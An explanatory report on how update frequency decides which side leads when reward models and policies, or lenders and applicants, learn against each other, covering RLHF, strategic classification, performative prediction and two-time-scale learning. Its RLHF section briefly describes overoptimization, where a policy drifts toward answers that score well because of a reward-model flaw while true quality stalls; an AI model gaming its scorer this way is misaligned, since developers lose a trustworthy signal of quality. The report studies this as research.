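# How often reward models and policies are updated, and which one leads in repeated strategic learning

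## What do a reward model, a policy and a Stackelberg game have to do with each other?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. It uses two learned models. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that produces an output for each prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that stands in for a person's opinion of the answer. Training changes the policy so that its answers get higher numbers. In some projects, developers also retrain the reward model on the policy's newer answers.

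Strategic classification, a separate line of research, studies a situation with the same structure, with a bank in place of the reward model and loan applicants in place of the policy. Its main tool is the Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

### Training on preferences

A pretrained language model has learned mainly to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the calendar of 2009. In the first step of RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it reliably answers the question.

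Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to demonstrate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out. So in the second step annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

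$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

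In the third step the policy generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after step one. The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The reward model is only an approximation of human preference, and without the penalty the policy may drift toward answers that score well because of some flaw in it. Past a certain point, further training can raise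 the score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty of this kind.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one of them scores a point higher. The best policy produces the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time with $\tau = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$. When the penalty is weak, a modest difference in score is enough to make the policy choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even if the difference doesn't reflect anything a person would care about.

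The scorer need not be a reward model fitted to human choices. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace the annotators' in step two. Developers also use language models to grade answers directly, for instance against a checklist written for each prompt. One reason is cost. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. "Judge" here means any learned evaluator whose verdicts train or select a policy, including a reward model. Some training uses no learned scorer, because a program can check whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right.

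However the reward model is built, the comparisons behind it usually concern answers that the policy gave before step three, and step three changes the policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the common remedy, which is to collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and optimize the policy against the retrained model. The reward model and the policy are then two learners, each trained using the latest version of the other.

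### A lender and its applicants

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. An admissions office could therefore use the number of books at home to predict success, but the prediction would become less reliable if parents learned of it and bought books just to raise the number. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with this example and models it as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a decision rule. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can then change his features at some cost. Contestant's payoff is the value of a favorable decision minus the cost of the change. Jury wants the decision to be correct for Contestant's original features.

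Now let Jury be a lender. Applicants have whole-number credit scores; those who score 50 or more will repay, and the rest will default. Applicants can also raise their scores without becoming any better at repaying, for example by signing up for a large number of credit cards (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021, *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*). Suppose a loan is worth 20 to an applicant and each extra point costs 9. It is then worth adding at most two points to get the loan, because two cost 18 and three cost 27.

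A lender who ignores this sets the cut-off at 50. Applicants with real scores of 48 and 49 then raise their scores to 50, get loans and default. A lender who thinks ahead publishes a cut-off of 52 instead. Applicants with real scores of 50 and 51 can reach it, but those at 49 or below can't, so the lender makes every decision correctly. The move from 50 to 52 follows an example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), which also points out that people who already qualified now have to spend effort to prove it.

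### Leading, following and equilibrium

A player's best response is the action that is best for that player, given what the other player is doing. For an applicant with a real score of 49, the best response to a cut-off of 50 is to buy one point, and the best response to a cut-off of 52 is to do nothing. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action first, and the follower observes it and responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader picks its best action, knowing that the follower will best-respond to it. In the lending example, the cut-off of 52 is the lender's best action when the lender leads.

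A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own action. The definition involves no order of moves. The table below reduces the loan game to two actions per side, with invented payoffs. Each cell lists the lender's payoff first, then the applicants'.

| | Applicants leave scores alone | Applicants inflate scores |
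|---|---|---|
| **Lender sets a low cut-off** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lender sets a high cut-off** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the lender leads, it can expect inflated scores whichever cut-off it chooses, because applicants get a higher payoff from inflating their scores under both the low cut-off (4 rather than 3) and the high one (1 rather than 0). The lender then gets 2 from a high cut-off and 0 from a low one, so it chooses the high one, and the applicants get 1. This pair of actions is also the table's only Nash equilibrium.

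If the applicants lead, they have to consider how the lender will respond. The lender would set a high cut-off if they inflated their scores, leaving them with 1, and a low cut-off if they were honest, leaving them with 3. They therefore leave their scores alone, and both sides end with 3. Only the order of moves has changed, not anyone's preferences. The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because the applicants would gain by inflating their scores if the low cut-off were sure to stay. They are deterred because the lender will see the inflated scores and respond before the payoffs arrive.

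The table treats the applicants as one player. This matters because a single applicant who inflates a score will not move the cut-off, and so has no reason to hold back. Zrnic and colleagues likewise describe the applicants by their combined action. With other payoffs, too, a player can do better by leading than by following.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Few lenders could work out 52 in advance, because few know what an extra point costs their applicants. A more common practice is to publish a rule, wait for new data, and fit the rule again. The theory of this practice is called performative prediction, where deploying a predictive model changes the data it is later used on. Juan Perdomo and colleagues started the field in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then. Strategic behavior is one of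 several causes of the change in data. A navigation app that sends every driver down the fastest road can make that road slow, even though no driver meant to mislead the app.

In the loan example, repeated retraining can settle on a cut-off that is not the best one. If there are equal numbers of applicants at every real score and the cut-off starts at 50, the applicants who report exactly 50 have real scores of 48, 49 or 50, and two in three default. The cut-off that best fits these data is 51, so the lender adopts it. Applicants who report exactly 51 then have real scores of 49, 50 or 51. Only one in three defaults, so rejecting the whole group would cause more errors than accepting it. Retraining therefore stops at 51, and the lender keeps making loans to people whose real score is 49. A cut-off of 52 would have avoided every error, but retraining on the data collected at 51 does not lead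 the lender to it.

A model like the cut-off of 51 is a performatively stable point. It is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Write $\theta$ for a model, $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once $\theta$ is in use, and $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D)$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on data $D$. The stable point and the best model a leader could choose, the performatively optimal point, then satisfy

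$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta)\big)$$

A model is at the stable point if the lender can't find a better one while the data that model induces stay fixed. To find the optimal point, the lender accounts for how the data would change with each model it considers, as a leader would. If the data come from applicants who best-respond, the stable point is a Nash equilibrium and the optimal point is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the lender leading.

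How much the difference matters depends on the case. Here the optimal cut-off of 52 is also stable, but retraining from 50 never reaches it. In general, the optimal model need not be stable, and if it isn't, a lender that found it by luck would move away from it at the next retraining. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal. Stable models are attractive in practice because confirming that a model is stable requires only the data it produces, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative. Even with that knowledge, the optimal model can be infeasible to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding the global optimum in strategic classification as computationally intractable.

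Retraining may also fail to converge. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2021) gives an example in which the data are a single number $d$ and the model is a guess $\theta$ at that number, no lower than 1. After each deployment the number moves to $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$. An institution that retrains sets its guess to the latest value of $d$, so the next value is $1 + 2\varepsilon d$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the process converges to 5, where the guess is exactly right. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the number grows without limit and the guess always lags behind it, although the number would have converged to 4 if the guess had stayed at 1.

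In that example the new number depends partly on the old one, so the world takes several rounds to react fully to a model. Brown and colleagues build the same delay into a simulation of loan applicants, in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Most of the theory leaves out such delays. It assumes that applicants respond in full to each published model before the lender looks at the data again, which means the lender always moves first.

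RLHF fits this picture loosely. The reward model corresponds to the lender, the policy to the applicants, and the KL penalty to the cost of changing a score. The exact solution given earlier, with its factor of $e^{r/\tau}$, is the policy's best response to a fixed reward model. But a policy reaches that response gradually, over many small updates, and developers may retrain the reward model before the policy gets there or long after. For strategic classification, Zrnic and colleagues proved in 2021 that when both sides keep learning, how often each updates relative to the other can determine which one leads.

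## Why does the slower player become the leader?

Suppose an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, while spammers can rewrite their messages every week. The spammers have time to find wording that gets past the filter, so the provider should judge a new filter by how well it works once spammers have adapted to it. This is the leader's problem. Now suppose the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours. By the time a spammer counts the week's clicks, the filter has already adapted to the new messages. Wording that beats Monday morning's filter is of little use, so the spammers now have the leader's problem and do better to choose the messages that will lead to the most lenient retrained filter.

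Zrnic and colleagues explain that a player who updates much more often than the other can settle near its best response between any two of the slower player's moves, because the slower player is in effect committed to its action until its next update. The slower player is therefore choosing among outcomes that already include the faster player's reaction. The same paper describes ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had surged.

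### The model

The decision-maker (the bank or the email provider) chooses a model with parameters $\theta$. The agents' combined action is $\mu$, which might stand for the length and wording of spam messages. The decision-maker's average loss is $L(\mu,\theta)$ and the agents' is $R(\mu,\theta)$, and each side wants its own loss to be low. Write $\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta)$ for the agents' best response to a model and $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)$ for the decision-maker's best response to an action. A player that leads has a loss that depends only on its own choice, because the other side's reaction is built in:

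$$SR_L(\theta) = L\big(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\,\theta\big), \qquad SR_R(\mu) = R\big(\mu,\,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)\big)$$

These are the two players' Stackelberg risks. The $\theta$ that minimizes the first is the decision-maker's equilibrium, and the $\mu$ that minimizes the second is the agents' equilibrium. Neither player knows the other's loss function, so each has to find its equilibrium through repeated play.

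In each epoch, the slower player updates once, and then the faster player updates a fixed number of times, $\tau$. The decision-maker takes the agents' timescale as given and chooses its own. It is proactive if it updates more slowly than the agents and reactive if it updates faster. Zrnic and colleagues have in mind online platforms, which can measure how quickly user behavior shifts and have the computing power to outpace it.

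### What the agents have to learn

The theorems need some assumption about how agents behave, and Zrnic and colleagues avoid tying it to one algorithm. They assume that the agents have vanishing regret. Regret is the gap between a learner's average loss and the loss of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. Against a slow decision-maker, the condition is that for each deployed model $\theta_t$,

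$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\mu_{t,1},\theta_t)+\cdots+R(\mu_{t,\tau},\theta_t)}{\tau}\right]\;\longrightarrow\;\min_{\mu}R(\mu,\theta_t)\quad\text{as }\tau\to\infty$$

where $\mu_{t,j}$ is the agents' action after their $j$-th update in epoch $t$. Against a fast decision-maker that reacts to $\mu$ with the model $\theta_R(\mu)$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R\big(\mu_1,\theta_R(\mu_1)\big)+\cdots+R\big(\mu_T,\theta_R(\mu_T)\big)}{T}\right]\;\longrightarrow\;\min_{\mu}R\big(\mu,\theta_R(\mu)\big)\quad\text{as }T\to\infty$$

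where $T$ is the number of epochs.

The second condition is much harder to meet than the first, although the formulas look alike. Under the first, the agents improve against a fixed model, and plain gradient descent is enough if their loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in). Under the second, they can learn little from the current model about what an action is worth. They have to take the action and wait for the decision-maker to react before they see the loss. Methods for this kind of trial and error exist when the loss after the reaction changes smoothly enough with the action and the set of actions is bounded. The agents must also act as a single player, as in the loan game.

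A small game from *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows how different the two kinds of learning are. The slow player picks the row and the fast player picks the column. Each cell lists the slow player's payoff first, then the fast player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/4, 1 | 3/4, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1 |

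Row 1 pays the slow player 1/4 more than row 2 whichever column the fast player chooses, so learning in the first sense, which compares rows against the current column, leads to row 1. The fast player responds with column 1, and the slow player gets 1/4. If the slow player had stayed on row 2, the fast player would have moved to column 2, and the slow player would have received 1/2. Learning in the second sense therefore leads to row 2.

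So a slow player can lead, but it benefits only if its learning rule accounts for the other side's reaction. Collina and colleagues proved that in long repetitions of this game, no strategy can both keep the row player's ordinary regret below 1/64 per round and bring its payoff within 1/8 of what the best commitment would earn. Their column player best-responds over the whole sequence of rounds, which makes it more sophisticated than the one in the 2021 model, but the two aims conflict for the same reason.

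### When the decision-maker is slow

A slow decision-maker wants to minimize $SR_L$, but it can't calculate the slope of that function without knowing how agents would react to a slightly different model. Zrnic and colleagues therefore let it use a search method that needs no slopes. At the start of epoch $t$ the decision-maker has a current guess $\phi_t$. It picks a random direction $u_t$, deploys the slightly shifted model $\theta_t=\phi_t+\delta u_t$, and waits while the agents make their $\tau$ updates. It then measures its loss at the agents' average action $\bar\mu_t$ and updates the guess:

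$$\phi_{t+1}=\Pi_\Theta\Big(\phi_t-\eta_t\,\tfrac{d}{\delta}\,L(\bar\mu_t,\theta_t)\,u_t\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\eta_t$ is a step size that shrinks over time, and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves the result back into the set of allowed models if it falls outside. A single step carries little information, but the guess moves further away from directions that gave a high loss than from those that gave a low one, so over many epochs it drifts downhill on a slightly smoothed version of $SR_L$. The decision-maker measures the loss after the agents have adapted, so the measurement already includes the effect of their reaction.

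If $SR_L$ is convex and the losses are bounded and don't change too sharply, then as the epochs get longer, the decision-maker's total regret over $T$ epochs, measured against its own equilibrium, is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. Its average excess loss per epoch shrinks like $\sqrt{d}/T^{1/4}$, so play approaches the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads, but slowly. Halving the bound on the average excess loss takes 16 times as many epochs, as does reaching the same accuracy with four times as many parameters. The method gets only one number from each epoch. The paper notes that, under further assumptions, a decision-maker could be more efficient by first estimating how agents respond and using that estimate to compute slopes.

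Endlessly long epochs aren't practical, so a second theorem gives conditions under which a constant length is enough. The agents now use gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta_\mu$, and they start each epoch where they ended the last one. Their loss must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared slope is always at least $2\gamma$ times the excess loss, so there are no flat regions away from the optimum. A second constant, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope can change. The ratio $\kappa=\beta/\gamma$ then measures how awkwardly shaped the agents' problem is, with higher values meaning slower progress. After $\tau$ updates, the agents' distance from their best response is at most

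$$\alpha(\tau)=\sqrt{\kappa}\,(1-\gamma\eta_\mu)^{\tau/2}$$

times what it was at the start of the epoch. The theorem requires this factor to be below one, which rearranges to

$$\tau>\frac{\log\kappa}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\gamma\eta_\mu)\big)}$$

With $\kappa=10$ and $\gamma\eta_\mu=0.05$, the numerator is 2.303 and the denominator 0.0513. The quotient is 44.9, so the guarantee requires at least 45 agent updates per epoch. At 45 updates $\alpha$ is 0.997, so in the worst case the agents end an epoch almost as far from their best response as they started. The bound on their accumulated error contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, which falls from about 357 at 45 updates to about 1.5 at 90. The required number of updates also rises quickly for harder problems. The agents' step size in this example is half the largest the theorem allows, and at the same fraction of the maximum, $\kappa=100$ would require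 919 updates.

A constant epoch length can be enough because the decision-maker's steps shrink. As each model differs less from the one before, the agents' best response moves less between epochs, and agents who continue from their last position have less distance to cover. If they restarted from an arbitrary point each time, the extra regret would grow in proportion to $T$, and its average would never vanish. The published proof has a small gap because it accounts for the movement of $\phi_t$ between epochs but omits the change in the random shift $\delta u_t$. Including that change adds a term of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, the same order as the regret of the search itself, so the overall rate does not change.

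In practice, a decision-maker could not calculate the right epoch length from this formula. It contains $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\eta_\mu$, which describe the agents' loss and learning rule, and the model assumes the decision-maker doesn't know that loss.

### When the decision-maker is fast

A reactive decision-maker has an easier job. The data don't change between the agents' moves, so the decision-maker can run ordinary gradient descent on its loss for the current $\mu_t$. Zrnic and colleagues require only that its model approach $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_t)$ as the number of updates per epoch grows.

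They first show that in the limit of long epochs, the agents' total loss equals the sum of their Stackelberg risks at the actions they took, whatever rule they used to pick those actions. So even agents who never consider the decision-maker's reaction bear its consequences, as the row player did when it settled for 1/4.

For play to reach the agents' equilibrium, the agents must also satisfy the second, harder regret condition. Their updates must depend continuously on what has happened so far, their set of possible actions must be closed and bounded, and both Stackelberg risks must change smoothly enough. Then the agents' average loss converges to the best they could get as leaders, and the decision-maker's average loss converges to what it gets by best-responding to them.

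This theorem is weaker than its counterpart for slow decision-makers. It takes the epoch length to infinity and then the number of epochs, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient finite epoch length. It also requires a population of agents, whose behavior the decision-maker doesn't control, to do the difficult part of the learning.

### More updates or larger steps

In the 2021 model a player is faster because it updates more often. Two learners can also update equally often, with one of them taking larger steps. The mathematics for this case is two-time-scale stochastic approximation, which, according to *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025), Ermoliev proposed in 1983 and Borkar developed in 1997. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, writes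 it as a pair of noisy updates:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k\big(f(x_k,y_k)-x_k+\text{noise}\big)$$
$$y_{k+1}=y_k+\beta_k\big(g(x_k,y_k)-y_k+\text{noise}\big)$$

Both variables move at every step $k$, but the step size $\beta_k$ shrinks faster than $\alpha_k$, so $y$ becomes slow relative to $x$. With $\alpha_k=k^{-2/3}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$, for example, the step size for $x$ is 10 times that for $y$ after a thousand updates and 100 times after a million. Because $y$ hardly moves while $x$ is adjusting, $x$ approaches $x^*(y)$, the value where it would settle if $y$ were fixed. Each update to $y$ is therefore made with $x$ already roughly at $x^*(y)$. The pair then converges to a point where $g(x^*(y),y)=y$ if both updates are contractions, meaning each would pull any two starting points closer together.

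Chandak also proves convergence when the ratio of step sizes stays constant instead of going to zero, as long as it is small enough. How small depends on constants of the particular problem. With a ratio that goes to zero, the designer can choose the step sizes without knowing those constants.

Larger steps also make the fast variable jitter more around its target. These errors cancel over time if the slow variable's update depends on them linearly, but if it depends on their size, they keep pushing the slow variable in one direction. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, worked out exactly when this matters. With step sizes of $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ for the fast variable and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$ for the slow one, the slow variable's mean squared error shrinks in the worst case only like $k^{-0.6}$ instead of $k^{-1}$. After a million updates, ignoring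 constants, that is 0.00025 instead of 0.000001. They also show that subtracting a running estimate of the push restores the faster rate, though only in a simplified model of the dynamics near the solution.

A slow player acts as a Stackelberg leader only if its update accounts for how the fast player will respond. Suppose, in an invented example, that a slow player chooses $x$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+xy$, while a fast player chooses $y$ and does best by copying $x$. If the slow player follows the slope of its loss with $y$ held fixed, it stops when $x-1+y=0$. Since $y=x$ by then, it stops at $x=1/2$, with a loss of 0.375. A leader would substitute $y=x$ into the loss before minimizing it, and would choose $x=1/3$, with a loss of 0.333. Slowing the slow player further would still leave it at $x=1/2$. This point corresponds to the cut-off of 51 in the loan example, where repeated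 retraining got stuck.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, combine both ingredients. Their leader takes smaller steps and also follows the total derivative of its loss,

$$\frac{df_1}{dx_1}=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dr}{dx_1}$$

where $r(x_1)$ is the follower's best response. The second term is the one that the slow player in the example ignored. It is often expensive to compute, and applied work may drop it. Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, split a game-playing agent into a slow network that estimates the value of actions and a fast one that turns raw observations into features. In their algorithm both networks update at the same intervals and only the learning rates differ. They leave out the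 second term and rely on the difference in speed, with a guarantee of reaching a stationary point of the game. As the invented example shows, such a point need not be the leader's best choice.

Zero-sum games are an exception, because one player's loss is the other's gain. When the fast player is at its best response, a small change in its action does not change its own payoff to first order, so it does not change the slow player's loss to first order either. The second term is then zero, and the slow player becomes the leader just by being slow.

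### Comparable speeds

What happens if one player is only slightly faster? The theorems of 2021 don't cover this case, and there may be no leader at all. Zero-sum games offer the clearest results. Let the slow player choose $x$ to minimize, and the fast player choose $y$ to maximize,

$$-\tfrac32x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$$

The fast player's best response is $y=2x$. Substituting it into the slow player's loss gives $\tfrac12x^2$, so a leader would choose $x=0$. If $y$ stayed at zero, the slow player could lower its loss by moving away from $x=0$ in either direction. Such a move raises its loss only because the fast player reacts. When both players follow their own slopes in small steps, play returns to zero only if the learning rate for $y$ is more than three times the rate for $x$. At equal rates the reaction is too weak, and both players move steadily away from the equilibrium.

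Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that such thresholds exist in general for zero-sum games. Earlier work had studied equal learning rates, where play can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind, and the limit where the ratio between the rates is infinite, where only Stackelberg equilibria remain stable. Fiez and Ratliff showed that some finite ratio is enough, and how to calculate it for a given equilibrium. The guarantee applies only to play that starts near the equilibrium, and only to zero-sum games, which strategic classification usually is not.

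### Ties and local optima

Zrnic and colleagues assume that each player always has exactly one best response. If the follower has two equally good options and the leader's loss differs between them, the leader's problem is no longer well defined. Collina and colleagues assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This is a common convention, but it is risky when the follower is still learning, because a follower with slightly wrong estimates may choose any option that is close to best. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024), in which both sides learn, uses a more cautious benchmark, which is the best payoff the leader can secure if the follower picks the nearly optimal response that is worst for the leader.

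The regret bound for slow decision-makers also depends on $SR_L$ being convex, which isn't guaranteed even when the decision-maker's ordinary loss is convex. Without convexity of $SR_L$, Zrnic and colleagues prove only that the search converges to a point where a smoothed version of $SR_L$ is flat. Under mild conditions this point is a local minimum, so small changes to the model won't improve it, but a very different model might be much better.

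### Followers with memory or foresight

A follower can update often and still react slowly. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies followers that respond to the average of all the leader's past actions, as several standard learning algorithms do. If the leader uses one rule for 1,000 rounds and then switches, the new rule takes another 1,000 rounds to make up half of that average. Such a follower may not satisfy the first regret condition, however many updates it makes per epoch, because its memory grows longer along with the epochs.

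A follower's foresight is a bigger problem for a leader that has to learn. In the 2021 model, the agents facing a slow decision-maker care only about their loss under the decision-maker's current model. A follower that cares about the whole sequence of rounds may accept losses now to mislead the leader. Collina and colleagues construct two games with identical payoffs for the leader, so a leader who sees only its own payoffs and the follower's moves can't tell which game it is playing. In one, the follower dislikes the outcome the leader wants, and the leader has to spend at least half the rounds on concessions to obtain it at the expected rate. In the other, the follower can imitate the first follower and collect the same concessions, so no learning strategy can guarantee the leader much more than half the payoff it could secure by commitment if it knew the follower's payoffs.

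A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can do better than by repeating one fixed action. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Collina and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A leader that commits to a single action gets at most 1 per round, since the follower always defects. Suppose the leader instead announces that it will defect in the first half of the rounds and cooperate in the second half, but defect for good if the follower ever defects. The follower's best reply is to cooperate until the final round, which gives the leader nearly 4 per round. The leader gains this advantage by committing to a rule for reacting to the follower, and a difference in update frequency alone doesn't provide that commitment.

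These limits concern worst cases. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) find that learning over repeated play raises the leader's payoff on average when the follower's type is unknown. They contrast this with a well-known result from dynamic pricing, which suggests that a leader can't learn effectively from a fully strategic follower.

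Agents may also choose their update speed strategically. In the 2021 model, their timescale is fixed and only the decision-maker can choose its own. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides could choose and both preferred to lead, each would try to update more slowly than the other, and they might not interact at all.

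## When is it better for the scorer to follow?

Suppose an email provider's spam filter can block only one of two phrases, and a spammer has to use one of them. Whoever chooses second wins. If the provider chooses first, the spammer uses the other phrase and every message gets through, but if the spammer has to choose first, the provider blocks that phrase and nothing gets through.

The phrase game is zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game following is never worse than leading. Let the scorer, meaning the player that publishes a model, have the loss $L(\mu,\theta)$, and let the agents gain exactly what the scorer loses. Then

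$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\theta}L(\mu,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{\mu}L(\mu,\theta)$$

The left side is the scorer's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads. Whatever the agents have committed to, a scorer that follows can still use the model it would have chosen as leader, and its loss then can't exceed that model's worst-case loss. The two sides are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium, and the phrase game has none unless the players randomize.

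Strategic classification usually isn't zero-sum, but the argument still holds if, for every model, the agents' best response is also the action that hurts the scorer most. Without that condition, the scorer can do worse by following. In the four-cell game from Collina and colleagues, the row player gets 1/2 by leading. If the column player led instead, it would choose column 1, and the row player would get 1/4. The condition fails in this game because the column player's best response to row 2 is the column that the row player prefers.

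In a zero-sum game, the agents lose whatever the scorer gains by following. But Zrnic and colleagues showed that in linear and logistic regression, both sides can be better off when the agents lead.

### A regression example

Suppose a scorer predicts an outcome from one feature. The true feature $x_0$ has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, and the outcome equals $x_0$. The scorer predicts $\theta$ times the reported feature. Agents want high predictions, and each can add at most $B=2$ to the reported feature without changing the outcome. The agents again act as one player, so everyone adds the same amount $\mu$.

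The error for one agent is $x_0-\theta(x_0+\mu)$, or $(1-\theta)x_0-\theta\mu$. Squaring it, averaging over the population and halving the result gives the scorer's loss:

$$L(\mu,\theta)=\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\mu^2\theta^2$$

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to a feature that predicts the outcome. The second is the loss from letting the manipulation affect the predictions. The agents' gain is $\mu\theta$, the amount by which manipulation raises the average prediction.

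If the scorer leads, it knows that the agents will add the full 2 to any feature with a positive weight. Its loss is therefore $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+2\theta^2$, which has a minimum of $0.32+0.08=0.40$ at $\theta=0.2$. The agents then gain $2\times0.2=0.40$.

If the agents lead, the scorer fits its model to whatever $\mu$ they choose, and the best fit is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+\mu^2},\qquad\text{so the agents gain}\qquad\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2}$$

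This gain is largest at $\mu=1$, where the scorer's weight is 0.5 and the agents gain 0.50. The scorer's loss is $0.125+0.125=0.25$. Both sides do better than when the scorer led.

The agents do better by manipulating less. If they added 2 instead of 1, the refitted weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and their gain would drop to 0.40, which they could also get by adding only 0.5. Agents who expect a refit therefore stop at 1, so the scorer can rely on the feature more heavily.

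Proposition 4.1 of the 2021 paper covers any budget $B$ and any number of features. With true coefficients of length 1 and no noise, the scorer's loss when it leads is $\tfrac{B^2}{2(1+B^2)}$ and the agents gain $\tfrac{B}{1+B^2}$. When the agents lead, the same formulas hold, except that $B$ is replaced by 1 if it is larger than 1. The order of play therefore matters only for budgets above 1, and it matters a lot when the budget is large, particularly to the agents. With $B=10$, a leading scorer nearly ignores the feature, and the agents gain 0.10, compared with 0.50 when they lead.

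### Agents who ignore the refit

Zrnic and colleagues compare the two Stackelberg equilibria. This report adds its own results for two simpler arrangements, calculated from the paper's formulas.

One scorer fits its model to unmanipulated data and then freezes it. Its weight is 1, the agents add 2, and the scorer's loss and the agents' gain are both 2.0. The other scorer refits immediately and faces agents who always respond to the current model as if it were permanent. These agents add 2 whenever the weight is positive, so the scorer refits its weight to 0.2, and neither side changes after that.

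| Arrangement | Weight $\theta$ | Manipulation $\mu$ | Scorer's loss | Agents' gain | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer frozen at its first fit | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Added calculation |
| Scorer refits, agents ignore the refit | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Added calculation |
| Scorer leads | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Zrnic and colleagues |
| Agents lead, expecting the refit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Zrnic and colleagues |

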